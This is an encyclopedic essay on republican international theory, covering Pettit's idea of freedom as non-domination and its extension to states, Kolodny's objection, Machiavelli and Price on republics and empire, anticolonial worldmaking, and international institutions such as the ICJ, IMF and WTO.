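# Non-domination among peoples and states in republican international theory

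## Freedom as non-domination, and why it was extended to states

Republican international theory is a branch of political philosophy that deals with freedom between peoples and states. It takes its name from republicanism, a loose tradition that runs from the Roman republic through Machiavelli and the English republicans of the seventeenth century to the American and French revolutions. It is unrelated to the programme of the American Republican Party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit led a revival of the tradition in the 1980s and 1990s, built around the idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is free only when nobody has unchecked power over them. Pettit and others have since applied this idea to whole peoples, and have asked whether a country can be unfree because another country, a company or an international body has power over it,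 even if nobody ever uses that power.

### The slave of a kind master

The standard example is a slave whose master is kind. The law lets the master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, and he could start whipping them tomorrow for no reason, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it. *Republicanism*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, adds two awkward consequences of that definition. The kind master's slaves must be freer than a cruel master's, and a slave who gets better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side must be getting freer. Republicans accept that this slave's life is improving but deny that he is getting freer, because he can do as he wishes only as long as his master lets him.

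Roman writers called the master the *dominus* and the relationship *dominatio*. Its opposite was the standing of the *liber*, the free citizen whom the law protected. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, gives two modern parallels: a husband with legal powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who may fire a worker at will. The husband and the employer may be generous, and may even wish they did not have this power, but the wife and the worker still depend on that goodwill lasting.

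The rival view has two classic versions. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle takes away a person's freedom only if it stops them from doing what they actually want to do. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century liberal, pointed out that a prisoner could then set himself free by learning to like prison. Berlin pictured freedom as a row of doors that must all be open, including those the person has no wish to use. Pettit accepts this picture but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door if he chose. A person who walks past such a doorkeeper does so with his permission, which in Pettit's view falls short of freedom.

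### Interference and arbitrary power

In this theory, interference is something one agent intentionally does to another's options. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, counts removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and misrepresenting it through deception, manipulation or a bluff. Penalties count because they change the option itself, since speaking one's mind and keeping one's job is a different option from speaking one's mind and losing it. An ordinary offer of a reward does not count, because a person who declines it keeps every option they had before, but an offer they cannot refuse does. Illness, poverty and bad weather may leave someone unable to make a choice, or exposed to somebody who can exploit the weakness, but on Pettit's account only agents dominate, whether they are individuals or organised bodies.

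Power is arbitrary, in the republican sense, when nothing checks it, and Pettit has come to prefer the word "uncontrolled" for that reason. Arbitrary power need not be random, unjust or badly used. A master's power over his slave is arbitrary even if the slave can predict what he will do. Republicans disagree about what would control such power. The political theorist Frank Lovett thinks it is enough that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain the person who holds it. Pettit and many others want the people subject to the power to control it themselves. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than a day's notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her the key, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. The disagreement matters when foreigners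 rule, because an occupier that governed by clear and reliable rules would come much closer to meeting Lovett's standard than Pettit's.

In Pettit's version, domination is subjection to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices when one has no control over that power, whether or not the agent uses it. Non-domination is secure protection against such power. Both come in degrees, depending on how easily the agent could interfere, what consequences it would face, and how severe the interference could be.

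An objection that goes back to William Paley in 1785 is that non-domination is a roundabout way of talking about secure non-interference. If we worry that the master might turn nasty, we could simply say that the slave's freedom from interference is fragile. Pettit answers that a master with an exceptionally reliable temper would make that freedom very secure and would still be a master. The two views also support different remedies. Improving the master's character can be enough to secure non-interference, but ending domination requires reducing his power. This reply seems right, but interference still matters. A community could regulate daily life down to the smallest detail without dominating anyone, provided its members properly controlled the rules, though few people would want to live there. Republicans have not settled how much weight to give non-interference alongside non-domination.

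### Private and public domination

Nobody can be free from domination in every choice, since one person's freedom to take whatever he likes would leave others at his mercy. Republicans therefore focus on the basic liberties, which are choices important to a normal life that everyone can exercise and enjoy at the same time. They include speech, association, religion, movement, the choice of occupation, and some rights of ownership and exchange. Each society has to define them in law and protect them.

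Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from anyone's power to interfere. The test depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, so a timid citizen may pass it and a defiant slave fails it. It also allows a fair amount of inequality. Some people may travel by private plane and others by bus, provided the rich cannot use their wealth to push the others around.

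Domination by other people, or by the firms, churches and associations they form, is private domination. Law is the main defence against it. Criminal law protects people directly, contract law lets them take action against those who wrong them, and rights to divorce or to join a union help them protect themselves. Pettit adds schooling, medical care and a basic level of income, because someone in desperate need may have to accept whatever terms a stronger party offers. If freedom is understood as non-interference, every law takes away some freedom, even if it protects more than it takes. For republicans, by contrast, a law that curbs the power of husbands or employers can create freedom, as long as those who live under it control the state that makes it.

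But a state strong enough to do all this is also strong enough to dominate everyone, which republicans call public domination. Pettit does not think majority voting alone can prevent it, because a permanent ethnic or religious minority would then always live under the will of others. He also rejects the requirement that each citizen agree with every law, because no state could meet it. Instead, he requires the state to act on terms that the citizens, as equals, jointly impose on it through elections, independent courts, constitutional limits and the freedom to contest decisions in public.

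The tough-luck test is the matching benchmark. Suppose the government decides to build a prison in someone's neighbourhood. She loses out and may go on opposing the plan. If the system of control works properly, she can still reasonably regard the decision as bad luck, like a storm. If it does not, she has reason to suspect that a hostile or indifferent will singled her out. As with the eyeball test, the standard is what she has reason to believe, and she might be mistaken about that.

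### From citizens to states

To extend freedom as non-domination from persons to peoples, Pettit starts by imagining a benevolent colonial government. It enforces good laws, its subjects can look one another in the eye, and private domination is rare. But the government could choose to treat its subjects very badly, and they could do nothing to stop it. Their position is like that of the kind master's slaves, with a foreign administration as the master.

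In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2024), Pettit recalls how eighteenth-century defenders of British rule in America answered the colonists. Parliament's laws bound people in Britain too, they said, so the colonists suffered the same interference and had no special complaint. Republicans replied that the British, unlike the Americans, lived under a government of their own. Joseph Priestley, the English scientist and dissenting minister, argued in 1769 that a power able to take one penny from the colonists could equally take their last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that independence may even bring more interference, since a new national government may pass more laws than a distant and neglectful empire did. Someone who equates freedom with non-interference has to call that a loss of freedom, which most people find hard to believe.

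Even an independent state that its own citizens control can be at the mercy of outsiders. Pettit gives several examples. A stronger state may threaten invasion or sanctions, or make it hard for a weaker one to enter important international forums. A multinational corporation may signal that it will move its factories elsewhere unless the government cuts corporation tax or relaxes its environmental rules. An international agency may withhold assistance until a government adopts the agency's preferred policy. As with interference between individuals, these actions remove an option or attach a penalty to it. The outsider's power also matters even if the outsider never uses it. A finance minister who drafts a budget with a foreign government's reaction in mind is in much the same position as a worker who watches her words in front of the boss.

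On this view, a free state protects its citizens from domination by one another, does not dominate them itself, and is not dominated by any outside power. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, quotes Pettit's slogan for such a state: "an internationally undominated, domestically undominating defender of its citizens' freedom as non-domination." Skinner has observed that early modern republicans similarly believed that individuals could be free only in a state that was itself free at home and abroad. Pettit also has a benchmark for relations between states, the straight-talk test, which is whether their representatives can deal with one another frankly.

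Gädeke also distinguishes international from transnational domination. International domination is the domination of a state as a corporate body, as when a powerful neighbour can dictate its foreign policy. Transnational domination is the domination of individuals across a border by a foreign state, a company or another person, as when a mining firm based abroad has power over the people of a valley. The two can occur together or separately, so protecting a state from its neighbours may do nothing for the people in the valley.

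Pettit argues that the domination of a state is bad only because of its effect on the citizens. Citizens escape public domination only if they control their state, and they no longer fully control it if an outsider can block or penalise its decisions. The outsider's power then affects their lives through the taxes and regulations that their government avoids for fear of the outsider's response, and the citizens are subject to a will they cannot check. International domination therefore undoes some of the freedom that good domestic institutions secure. Limits that a state accepts for itself, for example by signing a treaty, do not have this effect.

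The argument is simple because it appeals only to the freedom of individual people, but some republicans dislike one of its consequences. If the harm is that citizens lose control over their state, it is much less clear what harm an outsider does by dominating a dictatorship, whose citizens had no control to lose. Gädeke thinks that outsiders can take something even from such a people.

### Kolodny's objection

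The most thorough recent challenge to the theory's foundations comes from Niko Kolodny. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2023) argues that what offends us about slavery and caste is inferior standing. Kolodny holds that people have claims against subordination, his term for being set beneath others in a social hierarchy. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* (2024) describes such a hierarchy as made up of asymmetries in power, authority or regard. Kolodny is sympathetic to republicans and says they inspired him, but he thinks they have misidentified what troubles them.

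He objects that non-domination is impossible. If I am dominated whenever some will could interfere with me, and if groups can have wills, then everyone is always dominated, because enough other people could always band together against anyone. No institution could prevent this, because a people organised to keep its government in check would itself be another body with power over each of its members.

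Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, answers by separating two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, or it may only be possible *that* an agent with such a power will come into being. Only the first, an actual power and a fact about that person's life, is domination. The second is a risk, which deserves attention in proportion to its likelihood. A crowd of strangers who could overpower a man does not dominate him if they have no idea that they would act together. The hostile customers of a racist café do dominate a person who walks in, if each knows that the rest would back him up. Pettit compares citizens who check their government to drivers following the rules of the road. The rules help drivers avoid collisions together without giving them a joint plan for attacking cyclists, and a constitution can likewise equip citizens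 to restrain officials without equipping them to persecute a neighbour.

Pettit also argues that the two ideals differ too much for one to be a better statement of the other. Subordination includes having less influence or lower status than others, as well as being in someone's power. It requires that the people involved are aware of the inequality, whereas someone can be dominated without knowing it. Subordination is objectionable when nothing softens it, for example by making it brief or easy to escape, while domination becomes clearly objectionable when it threatens a person's basic liberties. As a result, goodwill can end subordination. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald could end Nora's subordination by regretting the power that the law gives him over her and declining to use it, but she would still be dominated until the law changed.

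This reply deals with the claim that domination is everywhere, but it means that whether a group dominates someone depends on what its members know about one another, which can be hard to establish and can change quickly. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, prefers a different defence, which she takes from Gädeke's later work. On that account, the ability to interfere at will counts as domination only when it rests on a lasting, structural imbalance of power. This avoids Kolodny's conclusion more directly, but it requires giving up Pettit's view that a mugger dominates his victim.

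The choice between Kolodny and Pettit has large consequences for relations between states. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be subordinate or superior to one another, and thinks it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. On his view, a weak country could not be inferior to a strong one, and any complaint would have to concern particular people on either side of the border. Pettit's theory allows states and corporations to dominate, so it can directly describe a colony or a pressured government as dominated. His distinction between existing and possible powers also applies to states. Almost any country would lose to a coalition of all the others, but that possibility alone does not make it unfree, whereas an existing alliance whose members know they can count on one another can.

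## Free republics that ruled empires

Kolodny thinks it a mistake to rank people beneath a collective body, but older republican writers readily called whole peoples free or enslaved, in much the same terms as they used for persons. Quentin Skinner's *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) reconstructs their view, and Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Liberty in Global Political Theory* (2012) summarises it. A free state acts on its own will, meaning the general will of its citizens, and does not depend on anyone else's. It loses its freedom if another state conquers or colonises it, or if its own constitution gives its rulers discretionary powers. On this view, an independent kingdom under an absolute monarch was enslaved, and so was a colony, even one with excellent laws.

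This definition does not address what a free state may do to others. A republic can keep a dozen cities dependent on its will without depending on anyone else's. Subduing dangerous neighbours is one way to stay independent, and several of the republics these writers most admired did this.

### Sallust and Machiavelli on liberty and conquest

Sallust's *The War With Catiline*, written in the late 40s BC, gives the classic account of how freedom made Rome powerful. He thought kings distrust able men because they see merit in others as a threat. Once the Romans had replaced their kings with two magistrates who held office for a year, able men no longer had to hide their talent, citizens competed for glory, and the city grew astonishingly fast. Rome began to decline after it destroyed Carthage, its great rival, in 146 BC. The Romans acquired a taste for money and then for power, and a government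 that had been second to none became cruel and intolerable.

Sallust does care how Romans treat the peoples they conquer. He contrasts his ancestors, who took from a defeated enemy only the power to do harm, with his contemporaries, who rob Rome's allies as if ruling meant doing wrong to others. But the peoples his ancestors disarmed were already at Rome's mercy. In republican terms, Sallust complains that a kind master has turned cruel, but he does not object to Rome being the master.

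Later republicans adopted his link between freedom and growth. *Machiavelli and Empire* traces to Sallust the belief that republican government and expansion support each other. *Liberty and Empire in Florentine Renaissance Republicanism* (Mowl 2018) shows that scholars in Florence, writing between about 1375 and 1515, borrowed Roman concepts to describe their republic's subjection of its neighbours.

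Machiavelli claims in his *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, written in Florence in the 1510s, that cities have gained territory and wealth only while they were free, because only republics pursue the common good. When a tyrant conquers a town, he alone profits, and he prefers to keep his possessions divided. In a free country, people marry and have children more readily because they don't fear that someone will seize the family's property, and they know that a capable child may one day govern. They work harder for the same reason.

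In the same chapter of the *Discourses*, however, Machiavelli says that the hardest servitude is subjection to a republic. He argues that it lasts longer and is harder to escape than subjection to a prince, and that a republic aims to weaken every other state to strengthen itself. A prince of ordinary human feeling, he says, will usually care for all his cities alike and leave them their trades and most of their old institutions. Machiavelli's main example of subjection to a republic is the Samnites, a people of southern Italy who held out against Rome for 46 years. After Rome subdued them, their country became almost uninhabited, and their envoys had to beg Hannibal for help against a single Roman legion.

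Shortly afterwards, in the chapter *That commonwealths have followed three methods for extending their power*, Machiavelli compares the ways republics have expanded. Some formed leagues of equals, as the twelve Etruscan cities did in ancient Italy and the Swiss did in his own time. Rome gathered allies but kept the supreme command and the seat of government for itself. Athens and Sparta ruled other cities directly as subjects. Machiavelli thinks direct rule useless, because holding down cities used to freedom takes a huge army, and Athens and Sparta had no allies to help supply one. He ranks Rome's method first and leagues second. Leagues rarely drift into war and easily keep what they win, but their councils decide slowly, their members are not eager for gains that a dozen cities must share, and they stop growing at about twelve or fourteen members.

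Machiavelli's explanation of Rome's success also shows how allies can become subjects without noticing. The Italian allies lived with Rome on nearly equal terms and supplied soldiers for its wars overseas. The peoples these armies conquered received Roman governors and recognised only Rome as their master. Each victory therefore strengthened only Rome, until the allies found themselves surrounded by Roman subjects and facing a power they could not match. They rebelled, lost, and became subjects in name as well. Machiavelli says they had enslaved themselves with their own efforts and blood. By the republican definition, they had lost their freedom before the rebellion, once they could no longer check Rome.

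### Armitage's republican dilemma

The historian David Armitage has described a republican dilemma in which liberty makes a republic great, greatness brings an empire, and the empire destroys the liberty. Sallust's account of the general Lucius Sulla shows one way this happened in Rome. Sulla led an army to Asia, won its loyalty by allowing it luxury and plunder that earlier commanders would have forbidden, and seized control of the state by force. Julius Caesar later completed the destruction of liberty that Sulla had begun.

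*Historicizing Liberty and Empire* reports Armitage's distinction between two versions of the story. Sallust blames a decline in morals, so a more virtuous Rome might have kept both its empire and its freedom. Machiavelli holds that no state can escape the pressure to expand. A republic that stays small risks conquest by its neighbours, but if it grows large enough to be safe from them, it risks losing its freedom to its own generals.

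On an influential older reading, Machiavelli chose expansion and was willing to lose liberty for it. Silva (2025), in *Machiavelli against Imperialism*, argues instead that he criticised Roman expansion and favoured a confederation. Some passages support Silva. Machiavelli blames the Roman Empire for wiping out the republics of the ancient world, and he advises the Tuscans of his own day to copy the Etruscan league if Rome's example seems too hard to follow. But he also says outright that Rome's method was the true one, and he recommends the league as the next best. The older reading fits those words better, though Silva is right that Machiavelli saw clearly how Rome's method harmed other peoples.

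Armitage's dilemma concerns only what the conqueror stands to lose. If a republic could rule an empire without losing its own freedom, the dilemma would disappear, but the conquered would be no better off.

### Richard Price on one country ruling another

Richard Price, a Welsh dissenting minister who supported the American cause, considered empire from the point of view of the people it ruled. His *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776) defines civil liberty as a community's power to govern itself by laws of its own making, without being subject to any outside will. A country is therefore in slavery if it must obey a foreign legislature in which it has no voice and over which it has no control, even if the ruling country is itself free. Price describes the empire of republican Rome as "one state free, and the rest in slavery".

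He gives several reasons for thinking this kind of slavery worse than subjection to a despot at home. The rulers live far away and never see the suffering they cause. Their interests run against those of the people they rule, since the more a colony pays, the less the home country needs to. The shame of oppression is spread over a multitude, so nobody feels much of it. A people acting together can overthrow one man, but they must fight a war to free themselves from a whole state. And a line of despots may by chance include a good one, whereas an assembly changes little over time.

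Price also explains why local self-government does not solve the problem. Suppose a province elects its own assembly, while the distant state appoints the governor and keeps the last word on legislation. Sooner or later the distant state will pass a law the province hates. The assembly protests, magistrates refuse to enforce the law, and juries refuse to convict. The distant state then takes over the judges' pay, changes how juries are chosen, moves trials overseas and restricts public meetings, and when all this fails it sends soldiers. Price thought Britain had just gone through these steps in Massachusetts. The distant state can take each step because it holds a power the province cannot check, and it held that power even while relations were good.

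Price argues that no past event can make such rule rightful. Conquest gives no more title than burglary does. Gratitude for protection is a reason to repay the favour, but not to obey. Even consent is not enough, because a people cannot give up its power to legislate, either for itself or for the next generation. So on Price's account a state may accept particular treaty obligations and remain free, but a treaty that handed its lawmaking to another country would be void.

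For Europe, Price proposed a senate of representatives from every state, backed by a common force. It would settle disputes and manage common concerns, while each state kept full control of its internal affairs. He rejected making one state supreme, which he thought would do more harm than the disputes it was meant to settle. Immanuel Kant published his better-known plan for a federation of free states nineteen years later.

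### The republics of the Atlantic

The Americans who won their independence with arguments like Price's went on to rule others. *Republicanism within IR* (Blachford 2019) argues that scholars of international relations (IR) have overlooked this because they admire the American founding so much. Many treat the union of the thirteen states as proof that independent states can escape anarchy, and some offer it as a model for Europe or the world. One of Blachford's main targets is Daniel Deudney, whose republican theory of security presents the early United States as the high point of the tradition and slavery as a relic of an earlier kind of society.

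Blachford answers with the history of actual republics. The Dutch fought for their independence from Spain and then took colonies in the Americas and Asia, partly to weaken Spain in Europe. The English Commonwealth of the 1650s invaded Jamaica and fought the Dutch for control of the slave trade. One of the American colonists' main grievances against Britain was its attempt to hold back settlement in the west, and after independence they expanded across the continent at the expense of its Native peoples. Haiti, where a revolution between 1791 and 1804 ended both slavery and French rule, was surrounded by slaveholding territories, and other governments, including the older republics, refused to treat it as a legitimate state.

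He concludes that republican freedom and domination abroad grew up together and that each helped produce the other. The evidence for the first claim is overwhelming, but the second is harder to establish. Spain and Portugal built empires on conquest and slavery under kings, so a state did not need republican liberty to do this, and Price and the Haitian revolutionaries used ideas of liberty to oppose empire. The history still refutes the view that conquest was an accident for these republics and that a fuller commitment to freedom at home would have prevented it.

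Self-government at home has not by itself restrained how republics act abroad, and republican theory gives no reason to expect that it would. Elections, courts and constitutional limits make a government accountable to its own citizens, but they give the people of a colony no control over it. A foreign parliament's power over them is as unchecked as a foreign king's. Citizens may object to what their government does overseas, as Price did, and may even stop it. But a colony that relies on this still depends on the goodwill of distant voters, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kind master.

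### Empire as enslavement

The leaders who won independence for British colonies in Africa and the Caribbean after 1945 reached a similar conclusion as subjects of empire. They included Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957; Eric Williams, the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago; Michael Manley of Jamaica; and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania. Getachew (2019), in *Worldmaking after Empire*, argues that they wanted much more than states of their own. They all thought a new state would remain exposed to outside power unless international institutions protected it, and Getachew calls their attempts to build such institutions worldmaking.

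They too described empire as enslavement, but the word meant more to them than it had to Price, who used it to name a political condition. Williams had written his doctoral thesis on the economic history of slavery and its abolition, and he and his contemporaries traced the ranking of peoples by race back to the Atlantic slave trade.

This history led them to define empire more broadly than rule by foreigners, as what Getachew calls unequal integration. Colonies and weak states belonged to international society, but with heavy obligations and few secure rights. For example, European powers often acquired African territory through treaties that treated African rulers as legally competent only to give up their land. Even formal independence gave limited protection. Ethiopia and Liberia belonged to the League of Nations, yet between 1922 and 1935 European governments tried to place them under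 international supervision, on the ground that they tolerated slavery.

The historian Merve Fejzula, in *The Impossibility of Black Sovereignty*, uses these two cases against the republican reading of anticolonial thought. Republicans recommend institutions like the League for checking arbitrary power, yet European governments used it to pursue their designs on both countries. She concludes that the problem with empire was the concentration of power as much as its arbitrariness. This is a strong objection to Lovett's view that effective, publicly known rules are enough. It is weaker against Pettit's view, because Ethiopians and Liberians had almost no control over the League's rules or how others applied them.

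### Three attempts to remake the international order

The anticolonial leaders began with law. In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which condemned foreign rule as a violation of human rights, called for an immediate end to colonialism and rejected the idea that a people must first prove itself ready for independence. African states, seventeen of which had joined that year, led the campaign. The resolution made colonial rule illegitimate, but it did nothing about the economic power of the former rulers and left open which groups counted as a people. Colonial borders cut across ethnic and national communities, and Pincus (2020), reviewing Getachew's book in *The Long Dialogue between Worldmaking and Empire*, reports that Getachew connects this problem with the secession of Katanga from Congo and the war over Biafra in Nigeria.

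Nkrumah saw federation as a way to deal with economic dependence, and Getachew (2021) sets out his view of the problem in *Kwame Nkrumah and the Quest for Independence*. Ghana paid for its development by exporting cocoa, whose price swung wildly on markets it did not control. Railways across Africa ran from the mines to the ports, and telephone calls between neighbouring countries went through Europe. Foreign lenders, donors and buyers could therefore shape a government's policy without ruling the country, a condition Nkrumah called neocolonialism. He wanted a United States of Africa with equal representation for its members and a central government able to tax, borrow and plan. The union would create a common market, build connections between African countries and stop the richer regions from taking all the gains. At his insistence, Ghana's 1960 constitution allowed parliament to surrender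 sovereignty to such a union, and Guinea and Mali adopted similar clauses.

Few other governments would go that far. By 1963 most African states had chosen the much looser Organisation of African Unity, which left their sovereignty intact, and in 1966 a coup overthrew Nkrumah. Against the Current (2021) describes the coup as US-backed. In the Caribbean, Williams championed the West Indies Federation, which joined ten British territories in 1958. It broke up in 1962, after Jamaica voted to leave.

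Pincus reports Getachew's explanation that Williams and Nkrumah underestimated how attached people become to sovereignty once they have it. He adds that the same attachment had defeated many plans for federation in the eighteenth century. Fejzula points to another cause, their opponents' fear that the strong centre both men wanted would treat member states much as the colonial authorities had. This was a reasonable republican worry, since a federation can free its members from outsiders and still dominate them itself. Pettit's later proposal that weak states form blocs avoids part of the difficulty because the blocs would have no common government.

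Nkrumah understood domination between states well, but he also dominated his own citizens, which gave the worry some support. Getachew attributes the failures of postcolonial states to the interaction of domestic politics with an unequal international order, not to the states' own defects. But she acknowledges that Nkrumah tied citizenship so closely to his party that he left no room for individual freedom.

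After the federations failed, Manley and Nyerere turned to the world economy. They compared poor countries to workers who must sell on terms that others set, and they wanted international institutions to redistribute wealth between states as a welfare state does between citizens. In 1974 the General Assembly endorsed a New International Economic Order, whose aims included better prices for raw materials, each state's full control over its natural resources, and regulation of multinational companies. Getachew calls these efforts the final and most ambitious phase of anticolonial worldmaking.

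The General Assembly could declare a new economic order but had no power to impose one, so the plan needed the agreement of the countries that would have to pay for it. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, their governments and a rising school of free-market economists turned against it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the American ambassador to the United Nations in 1975 and 1976, led the opposition there. Pincus notes that Getachew herself thinks its supporters expected too much of existing institutions. He doubts that any such project can succeed until politics also changes inside the rich countries. Most of these were democracies, whose governments answered to their own voters rather than to people in Jamaica or Tanzania.

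## Pettit's republican law of peoples

Manley and Nyerere needed the consent of rich countries that stood to lose from their plan. Pettit faces a similar difficulty in theory. He wants a world in which no people is dominated, but he assumes that strong and weak states will continue to coexist with no government above them. He set out his proposal in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) and restated it in the 2016 paper on the globalised republican ideal. The earlier paper's title alludes to *The Law of Peoples* (1999), in which the American philosopher John Rawls described the principles that just societies would accept in their dealings with one another.

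### How one state controls another

The 2010 paper starts from a general idea of control. One agent controls another's choice to the extent that it makes the other more likely to choose as the first agent wishes. This includes good advice as well as armed threats, so control in this sense is not in itself objectionable.

In an invented example, a small island state has to choose a company to run its port. One bidder comes from a large neighbour that buys most of the island's fish, and the other comes from far away. The chance that the island picks the neighbour's company would be 0.5 without the neighbour's influence but is 0.8 with it, although the neighbour has made no threat. The neighbour's control over the decision is the difference, 0.3, but whether the island has lost any freedom depends on how that difference came about.

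Pettit describes three methods that do take away freedom, a result he calls alien control. One is interference. The neighbour could interfere without threatening anyone, for instance by secretly circulating a false report that the rival company's cranes are unsafe.

Another is invigilation, in which the neighbour watches the decision and interferes only if it is going against the neighbour's wishes. Suppose the island, left to itself, would pick the neighbour's company half the time, and that whenever it leans towards the rival, the neighbour quietly steps in and succeeds six times out of ten. The neighbour's company then has a 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8 chance of winning. In half of all cases the neighbour does nothing, and a historian would find no trace of pressure in the archives. Even then, the island is choosing under supervision, because the neighbour would have stepped in if the island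 had leaned towards the rival.

The third method is intimidation. If the island's ministers believe the neighbour is watching and will punish the wrong decision, they may choose its company to be safe. The chance that they choose it can then rise to 0.8 without the neighbour intervening.

The same rise could also be harmless if the neighbour's engineers showed that their plan would halve the time ships spend waiting, or if its government offered a cheap loan that the island could turn down and be no worse off than before. Pettit counts both as reasoned influence. He also accepts interference that the affected party can stop. If the island asks the neighbour's coastguard to search suspicious ships in its waters, and can send the coastguard home whenever it likes, the searches do not make it unfree.

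In practice, these routes are hard to tell apart from outside. A minister who gave in to fear will probably say that the winning bid was better, and a state may find it hard to refuse a loan from the country that buys most of its exports.

Taken literally, the 2010 definition also awkwardly implies that a neighbour with no opinion about ports has no control over the island's choice, even if it could ruin the island over that choice tomorrow. This is because the neighbour does not make either bid more likely to win. In 2016, Pettit leaves out probability and defines domination by the ability to interfere without the other's permission or control. That fits the case of the kind master better, but researchers lose a quantity they could at least try to estimate.

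### Who can dominate a people

For Pettit, a people is the population that a state governs and claims to speak for. Its members need not share a language, religion or ancestry, and the state may be as simple as a tribal authority. When the citizens control their state, its laws and treaties are their own, so the people can act, make promises and come under pressure as a single body.

Three kinds of agent can dominate such a body. The most familiar are other states. The second are private bodies, such as a church that threatens a country's believers with excommunication, a terrorist network or a multinational company. The third are public bodies that states have set up by treaty, such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO). This third kind makes a remedy harder to find, since a new international institution may itself become a source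 of domination.

### A policeman, a world state or shared institutions

One possible remedy is a decent state strong enough to keep all the others in order. It might prevent a great deal of interference, but every other people would then depend on its staying decent, and Pettit rejects this remedy for the reason that he rejects the kind master. (Whether a very strong state could tie its own hands is a further question.)

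Pettit sets aside a world state because he thinks it infeasible. In the 2016 paper, he argues that states are locked into the present system. A state that dissolved itself would let another take over its territory, and he thinks all states are highly unlikely to agree to dissolve together. He leaves open whether people would be freer under a world state if one could exist. His argument about feasibility is convincing for a sudden merger, but less convincing if states hand over one power at a time.

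Pettit relies instead on international agencies and alliances of weaker states, two remedies that work together. He expects agencies to create what he calls common reasons. When governments meet regularly under agreed procedures, they have to argue for their proposals with considerations that the others can accept as relevant, because saying only that a rule would benefit their own country will not persuade anyone else. Over time, the arguments that everyone accepts, such as those about equal treatment or human rights, become standards that a weak state can appeal to against a strong one.

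Strong states may endorse such standards without following them. Pettit grants that many governments may be hypocrites when they claim to want a world of equally free peoples. But he thinks even hypocrites are open to argument, because a government that plainly ignores the ideal loses the esteem of other states and with it some of its influence over them.

### Nicaragua v. United States

A case Pettit mentions gives some idea of how much such arguments can achieve. In the early 1980s, the United States armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in early 1984 it had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Three days earlier, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, had written to the United Nations to exclude disputes with Central American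 countries from the Court's jurisdiction for two years. The Court ruled in its 1984 judgment on jurisdiction that this letter had no effect. The United States then stopped taking part in the case.

In June 1986, the International Court of Justice decided the main dispute in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The judges rejected the American argument that the United States was defending Nicaragua's neighbours. They found that the United States had used force unlawfully and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and ordered it to stop and to pay compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The General Assembly voted 94 to 3 to urge compliance, but Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. Nicaragua never received compensation, and a new government dropped the claim in 1991.

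Appealing to common reasons had some effect in this case. Nicaragua, a poor country of fewer than four million people, won a public ruling against a superpower under rules that the United States said it accepted, and hardly any government would vote with the United States. The ruling made American policy more embarrassing, but the threat to Nicaragua continued.

The economic part of the case matters at least as much to republicans. The United States had also cut off aid, reduced its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. The Court held that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries, but it did not find that any of these measures violated the general rule against intervention. On Pettit's account, penalising a people for its choice of government is interference, whether the penalty is military or economic. International law therefore protects weak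 states much better against force than against economic pressure.

### What lawyers doubt about international agencies

Legal scholars have doubted that international agencies can do what Pettit needs them to do. In *"Globalising sovereignty"?*, Thomas (2015) checks the assumptions behind Pettit's ideal of globalised sovereignty against the practice of international law and institutions, drawing most examples from international economic law.

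Economic law gives reasons for caution. In the IMF, a country's votes depend mainly on its financial contribution, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States holds more than 16 per cent, so it can block these decisions on its own. Appealing to common reasons will do little for a weak state if a strong one can veto the decision.

The WTO gives each member an equal vote and has binding procedures for settling disputes, so it should be a better case for Pettit. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, complained there in 2003 that American restrictions on online gambling broke American trade commitments, and it won. When the United States failed to comply, arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by withholding up to $21 million a year in trade benefits. But tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt the Antiguans who bought them, and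 the United States, which could easily bear the loss, still did not comply. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals court, which left the court unable to hear new cases from December 2019.

In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), the lawyer Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argue that powerful states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, because weak states then have fewer chances to trade favours across subjects and join forces. When an agency begins to restrict a powerful state, that state can move to a different one or make separate deals with individual countries. Benvenisti and Downs are not writing about Pettit, but their argument applies to his theory.

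Pettit is aware of part of this problem. According to the philosopher James Bohman's review of *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit requires that states be able to contest and control international bodies. But weak states cannot gain that control just by deciding to have it. They need some bargaining power before negotiations begin, so much depends on Pettit's other remedy.

### Blocs of weaker states

A bloc is a group of weaker states that act together to cancel a stronger agent's advantage. Pettit thinks such groups may be essential, because strong states may have undue influence over the agencies that are supposed to restrain them. He also suggests that countries rich in natural resources could combine to stop mining companies from playing them off against one another and damaging the environment.

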